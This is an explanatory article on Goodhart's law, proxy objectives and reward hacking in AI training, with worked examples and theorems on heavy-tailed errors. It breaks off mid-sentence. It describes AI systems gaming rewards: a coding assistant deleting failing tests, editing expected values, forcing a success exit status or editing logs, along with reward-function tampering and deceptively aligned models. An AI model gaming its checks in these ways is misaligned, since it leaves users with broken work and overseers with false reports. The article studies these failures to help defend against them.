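# Goodhart's law, proxy objectives and grounded rewards

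## Targets, proxies and the signal that training rewards

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people use it as a target. Economists and social scientists developed the idea to describe central banks, schools and police forces. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems to raise a score, and the score is rarely what they want. Developers who want helpful answers or working software have to use something they can compute, such as a rating or a test result.

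The *target* (G) is what the developers want to bring about, whether or not it can be measured. The *proxy* (M) is the quantity used in its place, and the *discrepancy* is the difference between the two, so M = G + discrepancy. Much of the trouble with proxies follows from this equation, because a search for high M is also a search for high discrepancy, even if nobody intends it.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose the monetary aggregate (a way of counting money) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked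 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line". The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile arrived at Campbell's law, which states that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more its use distorts the activity it should monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant, who sort the ways a proxy can fail into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), note that Campbell arguably had the idea first.

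### How training uses a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked answers. Training adjusts a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the network itself and an action is a piece of text. The *reward* is a single number for how well an attempt went. In each round of training, the policy makes some attempts, a scorer gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

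Suppose a coding assistant makes eight attempts at fixing one bug, and three score 1 while five score 0. In a simple version of the method, the algorithm subtracts the average score, 3/8, from each score. Training then makes the attempts that scored 1 more likely, each with a weight of +5/8, and the attempts that scored 0 less likely, each with a weight of −3/8. If two of the three attempts that scored 1 repaired the bug and the third tampered with the test, the tampering gets the same +5/8 as the repairs. The algorithm selects among behaviours much as a plant breeder selects among plants, and this works whether or not the model has any notion of reward or wants it.

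*Optimisation pressure* is how hard such a process selects. One can measure it by the number of attempts compared, or by how far training has moved the model from its starting point. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when pressure on a proxy weakens or reverses the proxy's relation to the target.

The oldest source of reward is a function that engineers write by hand. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robotics task in which engineers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue one. A better function would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but these conditions are easy to miss until the arm has flipped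 the block. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly by a route that the designers did not intend and would reject.

For many tasks, nobody can write a reward function. No formula identifies a tactful email, but most people can tell which of two emails is more tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a *reward model* on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

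The usual reward model rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer a score r and takes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that A wins about 88% of the time. Training fits r to the recorded choices. The language model then learns to maximise

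average reward-model score − β × KL divergence,

where the *KL divergence* measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, and the developers set β to make such movement cheap or expensive. They have a reason to make it expensive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

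A reward model learns to predict approval, which can differ from quality. Wang and colleagues give the examples of an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, which reliably won approval from human judges and are easier to produce than a better answer. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluator like a grasp. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI judge, which is cheaper, but the reward then has the AI judge's blind spots.

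The most recent of the three sources is a *verifier*, a program or procedure that checks an output, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, or a comparison with a known answer. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. Wang and colleagues argue that models can game verifiers because verifiable signals are narrow, although people often assume they cannot because a verifier does not have to predict anybody's opinion. If the verifier checks only the final answer, a model that guesses correctly and makes up its reasoning scores as well as one that worked the problem out.

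### From useful software to a reported pass

A coding assistant is a useful example because its reward looks about as objective as rewards get. Suppose a bookkeeper wants a function that calculates the late fee on an overdue invoice. The target is software that serves her. For training, the developers write six sample invoices with the correct fee for each, and the proxy is whether the code gets all six right. The training algorithm receives only a report from the program that runs the tests.

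Passing tests leave out most of what determines whether the software serves the bookkeeper. The six invoices don't cover foreign currencies, or an invoice that fell due on the last day of February. They don't check whether the code leaks customer data or whether the next programmer will be able to read it. They don't even show whether she needed a fee calculator, when perhaps she needed a way to send reminders. In the crudest case, the code contains a table of the six right answers and fails on the seventh invoice. More often, probably, the code is sensible but fails in some unusual case that nobody wrote a test for.

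The test program normally reports success because the code gets the six fees right, but it can also report success when the code is wrong. The test program is itself software, and it may sit in a folder that the assistant can edit. Test programs commonly report through an exit status, a number that a process returns when it ends, with zero for success. An assistant could therefore delete the failing test, change the expected fee to match its wrong one, or make the process end with a zero before it compares any fees. Wang and colleagues class test rewriting, along with exploits of logs and programming interfaces, as "environment-level" reward hacking, in which the model alters the medium through which its overseers observe it.

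The two losses need different fixes. More tests, and more varied ones, bring "tests pass" closer to what the bookkeeper needs. They don't prevent a forged report, because a process that exits early with a status of zero passes however many tests there are. Keeping the tests and the program that runs them where the assistant cannot modify them helps prevent forgery.

The report is the only part of the chain that enters the training update. The bookkeeper's satisfaction and the truth about the six fees affect the update only through the report. The report is therefore the *final signal*, the score that determines what training rewards, with no further check. Training makes any behaviour that produces a favourable report more common.

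Proxies elsewhere in the system are less dangerous than one in the final reward signal, because training can correct them. For example, a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests may in effect rely on the rule of thumb that code with few compiler warnings tends to be correct. When this imperfect proxy misleads the assistant, the tests fail, the reward is low, and training weakens the habit. No further signal corrects the final reward in this way. A proxy that a system pursues as an end in itself, so that nothing corrects it when it departs from the target, is a *proxy terminal objective*.

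A useful hint can become a target by accident. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly. To make learning easier, they also gave reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The blocks were a sensible hint about where the track went, but the designers made the mistake of counting them towards the same reward as the race, with no later check on whether the boat finished. A known way to avoid this problem is to make the bonuses "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses what it collected if it returns to where it started, so circling earns nothing.

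### The gaming surface

All of these cases fit one small causal diagram:

action → target → signal

action → anything else → signal

On the upper line, the action improves the target, which raises the signal. The assistant writes correct code, so the fees come out right and the test program reports success. On the lower line, the signal rises in some other way. The *gaming surface* is the set of actions that raise the signal without a matching gain in the target. The definition includes "matching" because many actions raise the signal in both ways at once. For example, code that is right only for the six sample invoices and a few others passes every test but helps the bookkeeper only a little.

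A system can earn reward in unexpected ways without achieving the intended goal. In the grasping task, it exploited the camera's point of view. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could earn high reward by giving good directions or by nudging users to prefer destinations that are easier to reach. An accurate survey of user satisfaction would not reveal the nudging, because the users' preferences would have changed. At the extreme, a sufficiently capable system might set its reward directly, since the reward is a number on a computer.

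*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a formula to honest past data, for example to predict which borrowers will repay. New applicants know the formula and can falsify the figures they submit, at a cost. Falsifying a figure changes the prediction but not the true outcome. Suppose that the formula gives some figure a weight β, and that inflating the figure by an amount a costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant gains βa in predicted score, so the best choice is a = β/c, and the prediction rises by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, the applicant inflates the figure by 0.5 and the score by 1. Doubling the weight quadruples the false gain. Other things equal, people therefore most distort the figures to which the formula gives the most weight, which resembles what happened to the monetary aggregates.

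Hennessy and Goodhart also derive a remedy. A statistician who knows what manipulation costs can predict how much will occur and adjust the formula, making the predictions as good as they would be with honest data. Applicants still pay to doctor their figures, since anyone who didn't would look worse than they are. The remedy is less promising for AI training because it requires a complete list of the figures that people can alter and the cost of altering each. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the false assumptions behind a gamed task are more likely to be details that never occurred to the designer.

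### Two meanings of "continuous"

A signal is *continuous with the target* when the target itself produces it, so the only way to raise the signal is to raise the target. The result of a chess game comes close, provided that people want only to win under the rules and nobody can tamper with the scoresheet. *Grounded rewards* come from the consequences of an action rather than from a judgement made before those consequences are known. The hope is that they come closer to this condition.

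In mathematics, a function is continuous if small enough changes in its input make only small changes in its output. The similar question for a proxy is whether a small discrepancy between it and the target does only a small amount of damage after optimisation. A thermostat that reads 0.2 degrees too high does little damage, because it leaves the room only 0.2 degrees too cold.

A signal can have either property without the other. The thermostat is forgiving of small errors, but anyone can hold a lamp to the sensor and leave the room freezing, so its reading is not continuous with the warmth of the room. A chess result does come from the play, but a single mistake can turn a win into a loss. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that reward functions are forgiving in the mathematical sense, because given even a slight misspecification, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from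 the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended. This depends heavily on what counts as slight. A test suite that misjudges one program in a million has a tiny average error, but that doesn't help if the search ends on that program.

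## Four ways a proxy fails

A search for programs that pass a test suite can end on a bad program for several reasons. The program may have been lucky (*regressional* Goodhart). It may be so unlike ordinary programs that passing the tests is no longer good evidence of quality (*extremal*). It may have changed the tests (*causal*), or somebody who knew about the tests may have written it to get past them (*adversarial*). Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished these mechanisms in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant presented simple models of them under these names the following year.

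In the basic model, the *regulator* is whoever acts on the proxy, such as a central bank, a school inspector or an AI developer. The regulator cannot observe the target G, so it keeps only the cases in which the proxy M reaches some threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure.

### Regressional Goodhart

In the simplest case, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise that is independent of G. Candidates can get a high M by being good or by being lucky, and those with the highest M are usually both. Selecting for M therefore selects for luck as well as for G.

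Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across the answers, true quality and the reward model's error each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

- The highest of 1,000 draws from such a distribution is about 3.24 on average. A perfect measure would therefore find an answer with a true value of about 3.2.
- The variances of independent quantities add up, so the proxy has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winning proxy score is then about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.
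- Quality accounts for 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the proxy's variance. The winner's expected true value is half its score, or about 2.3.

The last step uses a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which holds when quality and noise are both normal:

expected G = mean of G + (M − mean of M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

The developers get half the quality that the score indicated, but an answer picked at random would average 0. With a million answers, the winner scores about 6.9 and has a true quality of about 3.4, compared with 4.9 if the measure were perfect. The loss grows with more candidates, but true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of failure, true quality would always rise with the proxy, so a fall in true quality indicates that something else is wrong. This conclusion depends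 on the noise being well behaved, and theorems show much worse results when extreme errors are more common.

In regressional failure, the winner falls short of its score but is still better than the runners-up on average, so choosing the highest score remains the right policy. A proxy that correlates more closely with the target helps, as does a second measure with independent errors. The regulator can pick the winner with one measure and estimate its value with the other, which is why machine-learning researchers set aside some data for testing.

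Another remedy is to discount high scores, as the formula does. This corrects the forecast, and it can also change the choice, but only if some scores are noisier than others. In the example above, an answer that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 4 × 1/4 = 1. An answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice. This remedy has a weakness, according to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment. It assumes the regulator knows how noisy each score is, but a search over a very wide space will tend to find the candidates whose noise the regulator has underestimated.

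### Extremal Goodhart

Height can serve as a proxy for basketball ability because taller people tend to be better at the game. In an example of regressional failure, a randomly chosen man of 2.13 metres would probably play well, but not as well as the best professionals, many of whom are shorter. Extremal failure occurs when selecting for a high proxy leads to cases so unusual that the usual relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.

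Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In *model insufficiency*, the regulator has fitted too simple a formula to a limited range of cases. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and training then produces answers far longer than anyone wants, a problem they had seen in other experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of an answer L hundred words long is L − 0.05L². Between 100 and 300 words the curve is nearly straight, so a line fits it well. But quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls back to zero at 2,000, while the straight-line proxy is still rising.

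In a *change of regime*, the regulator may have learned the right relation for the cases it observed, but a different relation applies beyond some point. The simple model is G = M + x for proxy values up to some limit a, and G = M + y above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can tolerate. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) places the boat that circled to collect green blocks in this class. Following the course gave more reward than any slight variation on it, but the boat found a very different strategy that gave even more. The paper classes side effects as model insufficiency. For example, if a robot's reward doesn't depend on whether a vase breaks, many of the plans with the highest reward may break it.

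Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A language model can produce three outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature that the reward model happens to reward. Output C scores only 0.4 on true quality but the full 1.0 on the irrelevant feature, so its proxy score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64, the highest of the three outputs.

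Now let the model produce n samples and keep the one with the highest proxy. C wins if it appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if every sample is B, with a probability of 0.49ⁿ. A wins in the remaining cases, with a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Mean true quality is therefore

0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

For n = 4 this is 0.4 + 0.461 − 0.017 = 0.844.

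| Samples | Chance that C wins | Mean proxy | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few samples mostly replace B with A, which is a real improvement. Later samples mostly give C more chances to appear. With 19 or more samples, the developers would do better to take the first answer. The mean proxy score rises throughout, so they can't detect the problem from the score.

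The correlation between proxy and quality doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 0.88 over the model's ordinary outputs, higher than the 0.71 in the example with 1,000 answers, where selection did no harm. The proxy ranks C above both better outputs, but C is too rare to affect the correlation much. Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference, and that definition covers this proxy. They also note that a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. If so, early success is weak evidence that a proxy will withstand further optimisation.

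Gans finds a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead of repeated sampling. Training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(proxy/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Mean true quality is about 0.86 with β = 0.04 and about 0.55 with β = 0.005. As β approaches zero, the model produces only C and quality falls to 0.4. Gans therefore recommends a larger penalty when the reward may be wrong.

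Krakovna and Kumar describe the countermeasures as ways of taking the proxy less literally. One, *quantilisation*, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary outputs instead of taking the highest scorer. In Gans's example, the top half by proxy consists of all of C (0.02) and nearly all of A (0.48). Its mean quality is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.88, which is higher than taking the top scorer achieves with any number of samples. But the top 2% consists entirely of C, so the developers need some idea of how far down the ranking the bad outputs extend. They can also collect fresh human judgements of the new kinds of output and retrain the reward model, as Gao and colleagues recommend. In their analysis, repeated retraining reduces extremal failure but does not change regressional failure.

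### Causal Goodhart

Up to this point the regulator has only chosen among cases. Causal failure arises when it acts on the world to raise the proxy. A correlation between M and G does not reveal what will happen to G when somebody changes M, or changes something connected to it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three structures:

- Shared cause: target ← X → proxy. The regulator acts on X.
- Intermediary: target → X → proxy. The regulator acts on X.
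- Metric manipulation: the regulator sets the proxy directly.

Their example of a shared cause is general exam technique, which a teacher trains in all students. Scores on two different tests were correlated partly because some students had better technique than others. Once everyone has excellent technique, only the other influences on the scores still vary, and one test predicts the other less well. The same could happen if developers drilled all their models in answering multiple-choice questions and then used a multiple-choice benchmark to decide which model was best at office work. Strengthening the shared cause may do no harm, because it may raise the target too, but it makes the proxy a worse guide to what to do next.

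Acting on an intermediary between the goal and the proxy breaks the connection between them. Suppose that correct code produces a clean log file and a scorer reads the log. An assistant can then raise its score by editing the log, whether or not the code is correct. Metric manipulation is cruder because the agent changes the metric itself, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Krakovna and Kumar describe a game, Rocks & Diamonds, in which the agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area but can also alter the reward function so that it rewards rocks, which raises the agent's reward without delivering more diamonds.

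Causal failure can occur even when no one misunderstands anything. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has an accurate model of wind speeds and puts windmills where the wind is strongest. Enough windmills will slow the wind, so an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one.

Causal failure is recognizable because it disappears when the regulator only selects cases that already have a high proxy value. If developers choose among finished programs by running tests that the programs cannot affect, choosing does not change how good the programs are. But if an assistant may take any action that makes the tests pass, passing them may no longer indicate a good program. Reinforcement learning involves both selection and intervention, because the algorithm selects among attempts and each attempt acts on its surroundings.

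Garrabrant suggested inferring the causal structure from statistics and checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. His co-author Manheim doubts that this is feasible. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim thinks limited optimisation and frequent outside checks can avoid regressional and extremal damage, but that causal mistakes are harder to avoid. Even randomised trials do not settle the causal structure unless they test every combination of factors. His example of a causal mistake is China's campaign against birds that ate crops, which overlooked the pests that the birds also ate. He doesn't expect a rule to minimise side effects to help much, since the system would predict the side effects with the same faulty model. He expects such mistakes to appear after deployment, because test environments are usually too simple to contain them.

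A reader of Manheim's essay proposed making the system explain how its plan would affect the proxy. For example, if the system planned to raise people's scores on a happiness questionnaire by hacking the questionnaire, people could reject the plan without understanding how the hack worked. Manheim replied that this works only where people understand the domain, and often they do not.

For tampering, Krakovna and Kumar suggest redesigning the system to remove the incentive. One option is *approval-direction*, in which the system takes the action an overseer would most approve of. This is close to the opposite of a grounded reward, because the overseer judges the action in advance.

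### Adversarial Goodhart

The remaining failures involve another party, the *agent*, with goals of its own. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent knows which proxy the regulator will use and prepares the cases from which the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law and offer a small model. The regulator's proxy is its goal plus some irrelevant quantity X, and the agent selects on its own goal multiplied by X:

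regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X

agent's proxy = agent's goal × X

An example shows why someone might select on such a product. Suppose a company supplies training data for AI models and wants models that recommend its products. It knows that the developers will keep the models with the best benchmark scores, and that the benchmark rewards a confident tone (X) as well as quality. So it supplies data that produce confident models that recommend its products and hesitant models that disparage them. X and the company's goal are both +1 for the confident models and both −1 for the hesitant ones, so X times the goal is +1 for every model. Across all the models there is no bias towards the company. But the developers select for high scores, and therefore for confidence, so the models they keep recommend the company's products.

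The agent may also be the AI system in training. Krakovna and Kumar count *deceptive alignment* as adversarial. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers do not share, and it behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Developers use good behaviour in training as a proxy for good behaviour in general, and such a model deliberately meets that proxy to serve its own goal.

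In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the incentive changes the agent's goal from its original goal to

original goal + regulator's proxy.

The agent then looks for something that affects the proxy but the regulator had treated as fixed, such as the number of cobras in captivity. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects strongly on the proxy, which makes regressional or extremal failure worse.

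Reinforcement learning creates this kind of incentive whenever it rewards a proxy. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the idea from artificial rewards to real regulations. A language model trained by reinforcement learning in a regulated setting can learn to exploit gaps in the rules because doing so raises its reward, even though nobody told it to look for them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

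Adversarial failure typically begins when other parties learn what the proxy is, so older data may not show the failure. Hennessy and Goodhart find that standard cross-validation, which tests a formula on a held-out part of the data, fails to detect the bias that manipulation causes. The held-out data, like the rest, were collected before the manipulation began.

No good general countermeasure exists, though regulators can keep the proxy secret, vary it at random or use several at once. Secrecy works against people who cannot discover the formula, but poorly against a system that can work out from its rewards what scores well.

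### Disputes about the categories

Critics have objected that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. An executive with a bonus tied to earnings may falsify the accounts or cut research to raise this year's profit. Both count as adversarial, but an audit can catch only the falsified accounts. The category also overlaps with the others, because it is defined by who acts rather than by how the relation between proxy and goal fails. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where to put it because an adversary can exploit regressional, extremal and causal weaknesses. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a borderline case. People defer to a powerful person in arguments, so winning arguments becomes a worse sign of being right, even if nobody is trying to deceive that person.

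A deeper objection is that regressional failure is not what Goodhart meant. He described a regularity that collapses under pressure, but in the example with 1,000 answers, expected quality is half the proxy score across the whole range. A regulator who knew this would expect high-scoring answers to fall short of their scores. The correlation does drop from 0.71 over all the answers to about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy, which makes the proxy much worse at ranking the answers that matter. But this happens with any imperfect measure over a narrow range of scores.

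The objection seems historically right. The central banks were trying to control the economy with their monetary aggregates, and Hennessy and Goodhart's model of the law for machine learning is about people who falsify their figures. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions. Regressional failure is still worth keeping on the list for practical reasons. It occurs alongside the other failures, and developers who confuse it with them will respond wrongly. For instance, more candidates help in the example with 1,000 answers but are disastrous in Gans's example.

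Mateusz's *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, drops the four categories and classifies failures by what the regulator got wrong. Given a diagram of what causes what, the regulator can be wrong about which arrows exist (structure), how strongly or in what shape one quantity affects another (function), or how the chance elements behave (randomness). Causal Goodhart is an error of structure, and extremal Goodhart is an error of function. Adversarial Goodhart is one way the world can differ between when the regulator learns and when it acts. Random noise added to the target is a mild problem in this scheme because it doesn't change which action is best. The scheme is tidier, but it treats every failure as the regulator's mistake, which makes it easy to overlook that somebody else may be working to cause that mistake.

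Researchers use the labels loosely, so a label on its own is poor evidence of what went wrong. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) concerns AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then do something else, such as promising to read each file individually and then loading them all at once. A reward based only on the text cannot distinguish these systems from ones that keep their promises, and nine human raters could not do so reliably either. The paper classes this failure as regressional, but the reward leaves out an entire aspect of the behaviour, so it could equally be called model insufficiency, like the reward that did not depend on the vase. Gao and colleagues call active manipulation of the proxy adversarial, while Krakovna and Kumar call tampering causal.

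### Honest optimisers and signals from the target

An optimiser that has no goals of its own, hides nothing and only searches for the highest proxy score still produces regressional failure, because picking the best of 1,000 scores involves no deceit. It also produces extremal failure, because enough sampling will turn up output C. It can produce causal failure too, as the windmill builder does. An assistant that tidies a folder in good faith may delete a failing test along with the clutter. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, separate from how the system generates candidates. On this view, making the system more honest does not help close the gap.

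Honesty prevents the optimiser from scheming against its developers, but other people can still game the proxy it uses. For example, a truthful assistant that ranks web pages by a formula will still recommend pages whose owners have studied the formula and tailored their pages to score well.

The alternative is to change the signal. If the signal were strictly continuous with the target, all four failures would disappear, because there would be no discrepancy to select for. Real signals that come from the target usually fall short of this, and the four categories help show where. In chess, a weaker player sometimes wins, so the best record among 1,000 players after a few games overstates the skill of the player who holds it. This is regressional failure, and more games reduce it. The wind itself turns a wind gauge, but the gauge reads too low in a gale, which is extremal failure.

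Causal failure depends on whether anything other than the target can affect the signal. If the target alone drives the signal, no shared cause can confound the two. But the optimiser must also be unable to reach any intermediary, such as a log file, or the final number itself. When only the target can affect the signal, adversaries also lose most of their opportunities, provided that the rewarded outcome is the one the regulator wants. In the cobra story, the reward was tied to a real outcome, dead cobras, but the authorities wanted fewer live ones. A dead cobra is a sign of that only if somebody caught it in the wild.

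## Proofs about strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy

The example with 1,000 answers assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. Several theorems describe what happens under other assumptions as optimisation pressure on the proxy grows without limit.

### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) of exceeding a high value x. A tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

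e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

A tail that is not heavy is called *light*. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a value ten standard deviations above its mean has a probability of less than 10⁻²³. A variable that follows a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ has a heavy tail. On average, it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws and 20 once in 8,000. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

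*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how the tail of the discrepancy affects selection. Suppose the target G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is independent of G, and developers keep only candidates whose proxy M = G + discrepancy exceeds a threshold m. A perfect candidate (G = 1) needs a discrepancy above m − 1, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs a discrepancy above m.

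If the discrepancy is exponential with a mean of 0.01, a perfect candidate is e¹⁰⁰ times more likely to pass than the worst one, however high the threshold. The average target among those selected levels off at 0.99. If the discrepancy follows the 1/x³ power law and the threshold is 1,000, a discrepancy above 999 is only 0.3% more likely than one above 1,000. Selection then hardly depends on the target, and the average target is close to 0.5, the same as for a random pick. As the threshold rises towards 1,000, the average target first rises and then drops sharply. Over part of that range, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers is negative, because worse candidates need larger discrepancies to pass, and large power-law discrepancies tend to overshoot the threshold by more.

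For this kind of discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, trouble starts when developers keep a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, they can safely narrow the selection to about the top half, and with 0.99, to the top 14%. Narrowing it to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold for every distribution. When the target also follows a power law, developers can be much more selective before trouble starts, and if the target has the heavier tail, the highest proxy scores become an excellent guide to the target.

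Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- *No Goodhart*: proxy and target stay positively correlated among the selected candidates, and the expected target approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation fades to zero, but the expected target still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected target stays below some level short of its maximum.
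- *Strong*: the expected target falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the power-law example is strong under its definitions but weak under the newer ones. The newer definitions are more useful to a developer, who cares about the target more than the correlation, but their "weak" category includes both a harmless plateau at 0.99 and a collapse to 0.5.

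Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the discrepancy depend on the target. When the two are jointly normal with means of zero, write a for the variance of the target, b for the variance of the discrepancy and c for their covariance. For a high threshold m,

expected G given M > m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and no covariance, the expected target is 80% of the threshold. If the discrepancy tends to be higher for better candidates (c = 0.4), the expected target drops to 68%. If the discrepancy tends to be lower for better candidates (c = −0.4), the expected target rises to 133%, since a candidate must be very good to score well despite the discrepancy. All three cases are benign. The result assumes that the target varies more than the discrepancy (a > b). With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected target is −25% of the threshold, but such a proxy correlates negatively with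 the target from the start, so developers have a chance to notice.

Dependence does much more damage when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of strong Goodhart, the target is exponential with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large discrepancies occur mostly where there is little of the target. In one version, the discrepancy exceeds x with a probability of 1/x², and the candidates that exceed x have an average target of only 1/x². Now select for M > 20. The target alone exceeds 20 about twice in a billion draws, whereas the discrepancy does so once in 400. Nearly every selected candidate is there because of its discrepancy, and the expected target is about 1/400. A random pick would have given 1. In general, the expected target falls as

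(η/m)^(k−1),

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and k is the power at which its density declines (3 in this version). A lighter tail means a larger k and a faster fall, because only candidates with even less of the target can then reach a given discrepancy. So heavier tails aren't always worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected target falls to minus infinity under strong optimisation of the proxy, although the discrepancy between proxy and target averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target. The discrepancy only has a slightly heavier tail for worse candidates, with a density that declines roughly as 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x⁵. Developers would not detect this problem by checking the proxy's average error and variance at each level of the target.

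The paper also describes a simulated recommender system whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score (61,099) scores 986 on the target, while the best setting scores 56,539. The discrepancy between proxy and target appears to have a heavy tail, possibly because of feedback between the system and its users. The paper presents this toy model as suggestive only.

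### Penalties on distance from the starting model

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet achieve no more of the target than the starting model.

Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose that under the starting model the error exceeds x with a probability of 1/x³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy produces them once in 1,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. These errors average 15,000, so the mean reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is roughly

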